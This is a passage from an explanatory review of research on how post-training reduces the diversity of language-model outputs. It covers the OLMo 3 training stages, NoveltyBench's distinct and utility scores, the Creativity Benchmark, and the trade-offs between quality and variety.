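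The researchers then compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score. Six scores came from reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer and whose scores post-training often maximizes. Four came from judge models, and 56 came from language models, based on the probability each model assigned to the answer. All three kinds agreed less well with the human averages when readers disagreed about an answer or when the answers were of similar quality.

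Part of this drop would occur even if the judge were equally accurate on all answers, because answers of similar quality leave less variation to predict. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with the human averages across all answers, the correlation falls to about 0.35 in a subset where those averages are half as spread out, with no change in the judge's errors. Answers that divide readers also tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are far apart. The drop is therefore weak evidence that automatic scores are worse on contested answers.

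The practical worry doesn't depend on the drop, however. If readers on average like two answers equally but a reward model scores one slightly higher, training can turn that small error into near-total repetition. A common method maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier model, which keeps the new model from changing too much. The best solution is

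new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward. Suppose two story endings are equally probable at first, one has a reward 0.5 higher than the other, and β is 0.1. The solution makes the favored ending e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other. Even a perfect reward model for the average reader would have a similar effect on story A at 3.1 and stories B and C at 3.

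### Quality and diversity through post-training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured quality and diversity at each stage of training in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI has released the base model and the intermediate versions of two assistants. "Think" writes out its reasoning before it answers, and "Instruct" answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

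Each version wrote 16 stories for each of 500 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Diversity is the average cosine distance between stories for the same prompt, and the Vendi score gives the effective number of different stories among the 16. For quality, GPT-4.1 mini compared each version's stories with the base model's.

| | Average distance | Vendi score | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
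| Base model | 0.540 | 6.9 | |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after preference training | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final version | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after preference training | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final version | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |

Fine-tuning brought most of the gain in quality and most of the loss of diversity. Think's win rate then had almost no room to rise and stayed between 96.8% and 98.0%, while the average distance fell by another 17%. The win rate alone would have suggested that the later stages changed little. The developers trained Instruct from the fine-tuned version of Think, and its lineage began by regaining a little diversity and losing a little quality.

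Fine-tuning narrowed Think much more than Instruct when Karouzos and colleagues averaged over all 15 of their tasks, which also included summaries, mathematics and programming. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and only 4% in preference training, while Instruct lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. The researchers attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data, since only two models wrote Think's example answers and Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Both final versions kept little more than a third of the original diversity.

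Six other models had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their stories were 97% to 101% as diverse as the base model's but won only 49% to 55% of comparisons with them. None of these models was trained with a reward specific to creative writing, so the result doesn't show whether training can improve stories without making them more alike.

The win rates came from a judge model, and Tutone and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that people would find the later stories as much better as the judge did. Karouzos and colleagues treat the win rates as supplementary. But the base model's stories probably were worse. Their lexical diversity, measured by distinct n-grams with a correction for length, was 0.23, compared with about 0.80 for the final versions, which suggests that the base model often got stuck repeating phrases. Some of its 6.9 effective stories may therefore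 have been different kinds of failure.

On six tasks where a program could check the answers, the researchers measured diversity among correct answers alone, to separate the loss of errors from the loss of good alternatives. When they excluded wrong answers, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a task that required following precise instructions, such as a format or length. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics problems, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. A fall in diversity can therefore be mostly a loss of good alternatives or mostly the result of fewer mistakes. Stories have no correct answers, so a similar test would have to compare only stories that readers considered good.

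### Counting only answers that add something

A benchmark can measure quality and diversity together by giving credit for quality only when an answer is new. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) do this in *NoveltyBench*, which has 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers each prompt ten times in separate conversations at a temperature of 1.

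The benchmark sorts the ten answers into functional classes. Two answers belong to different classes if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names would belong to the same class. The researchers labeled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to apply it. That model compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing class and starts a new class if none matches. The first score is simply the number of classes:

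distinct = number of functional classes among the k answers

The second score, utility, also depends on quality. It assumes a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i, from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, then

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ, summed over i from 1 to k

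The researchers set p to 0.8. The sum is the total value the user can expect from new answers. The fraction in front divides that total by the number of answers the user can expect to read, which is 4.46 when ten are available. Utility is therefore the average value per answer read, with repeats worth nothing.

Every metaphor in the two pools is rated 8. Suppose that in pool A the thief comes fourth, the fire comes eighth and the rest are rivers. Only the first, fourth and eighth answers count, with weights of 1, 0.512 and 0.210, so pool A's utility is 8 × 1.722 / 4.46, or 3.1. Pool B's utility is 8. The distinct scores are 3 for pool A and 10 for pool B. Ten copies of a perfect answer would have a mean quality of 10 but a utility of only 2.24.

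The 2025 results cover 20 models, all of them now old. The following are some of them.

| | Distinct (out of 10) | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models usually gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of the 20 models, but their quality was so low that its utility was below GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B gave fewer distinct answers than Llama 3.2 1B but had the highest utility of any model.

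Gemma's lead may come partly from the scoring. The quality scores came from a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 2 27B also had a higher utility than Llama 3.1 405B, despite giving slightly fewer distinct answers. Its answers may have been better, or the reward model may be biased toward the style of Gemma models.

The trained model that sorts the answers also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. If it wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent answers at random, ten restatements of one idea would count as about two classes, so the lowest scores in the table may be hard to distinguish from complete repetition.

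Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts the team had written, as a human baseline. Their answers were more varied than eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues regard these answers as a low estimate of human variety because all eight people work or study at one institution. But the eight also knew that the benchmark was about variety, which may have led them to avoid obvious answers.

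Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers helped only a little. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models became about as varied as the eight people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also had higher utility than the people. The models could produce other good answers, but rarely did when each conversation started afresh. Asking again therefore helps a single user, but people who each ask once will still receive similar answers.

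Later evidence from NoveltyBench is sparse. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects models' scores on many creativity benchmarks. It lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on two creative-writing leaderboards, but no NoveltyBench score for that model or for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models' quality is thus easier to look up than their variety. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) used NoveltyBench to test a training method that rewards answers for both value and originality. Training on the benchmark's 1,000 real prompts raised both quality and novelty scores on the other 100, so improving one does not have to lower the other.

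### Popular models and varied models

*Creativity Benchmark*, by the company Springboards.ai, keeps the two measurements separate, so readers can decide how to weigh them. It tested 16 models on marketing ideas for 100 brands. For quality, 678 people who work in advertising and marketing made 11,012 comparisons between two anonymous answers to the same request. The researchers summarized these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ such that

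P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The quality scores of the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.45, so the strongest would win about 61% of their direct comparisons. To measure diversity, the researchers had each model answer every request ten times and averaged the cosine distances between its answers.

DeepSeek Chat was the most popular model overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied answers. For ordinary campaign ideas, Gemini was among the less popular models. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the three most popular for those ideas, though it was one of the most repetitive overall. An agency that chose a model by popularity alone could easily pick one that gives several versions of the same campaign. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on both measures, so there was no strict trade-off between popularity and variety.

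The small gaps in popularity could mean that the ideas were different but equally good, or that they were nearly identical, because votes would split evenly in either case. Participants could also declare a pair too similar to choose between. Comparing two answers lets people notice sameness that they would miss in a single answer, but the resulting strengths do not distinguish equal quality from a repeated idea.

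The researchers also had three judge models make the same comparisons under three sets of instructions. For each kind of request, they correlated the judges' rankings of the 16 models with the practitioners' rankings. The 27 correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. Only five reached about 0.5, the level at which a rank correlation across 16 models is unlikely to be due to chance. Using these judges instead of people would therefore have made the quality ranking less trustworthy and added no information about diversity.

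### When sameness costs little

Diversity is not worth having for its own sake. A program that prints random words would score well on many diversity measures, but nobody would want its stories. Llama 3.2 1B is a mild example of this problem. Utility avoids the problem if its quality scores are sound, because a new but useless answer adds almost nothing to it. The distinct score alone does not avoid it, and neither does cosine distance, as *Creativity Benchmark* warns.

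A harder objection to answer is that each reader is still better off with a good common story than with a worse unusual one. Suppose one model always gives the same answer, of quality 9, and another gives ten different answers of quality 5. A user who reads one answer gets 9 from the first model and 5 from the second. A user who reads two gets 9 from the first, because the repeat adds nothing, and 10 from the second. The models break even when users read 1.8 answers on average, which means that p, the probability that a user asks for another answer, is about 0.44. NoveltyBench sets p at 0.8, which gives the varied model a utility of 5 and the repetitive one 2.02. The choice of p therefore determines how much quality a gain in variety is worth, but nobody has yet measured how often people ask for another answer.

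Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they varied p for the Llama and Gemma models. Larger models had higher utility when only the first answer counted, as it would for a reader who wants one story, but their utility fell faster as p rose.

Utility also measures what one user gains by asking repeatedly, so it misses the loss of variety when a thousand users each ask once and publish similar stories. For each of them p is 0, and utility is just the quality of the first answer. To measure that loss, researchers would have to pool answers across users and estimate how much readers gain from variety, including readers whose tastes differ from the average. A reward model that predicts one score for everyone can't provide that estimate.

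In some tasks, sameness is harmless or desirable. For example, Jain and colleagues' question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time. NoveltyBench handles such cases by leaving out prompts with a single correct answer, rather than through its formula. For some of the remaining prompts, it is debatable whether answers should vary. GPT-4o answered "What's the best car to get in 2023?" with the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid five times in a row, while eight people named eight different cars. A buyer may prefer consistent advice, but giving every buyer the same advice could displace a wide range of reasonable choices. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues leave open how much variety users want from such answers and call for studies that ask them.
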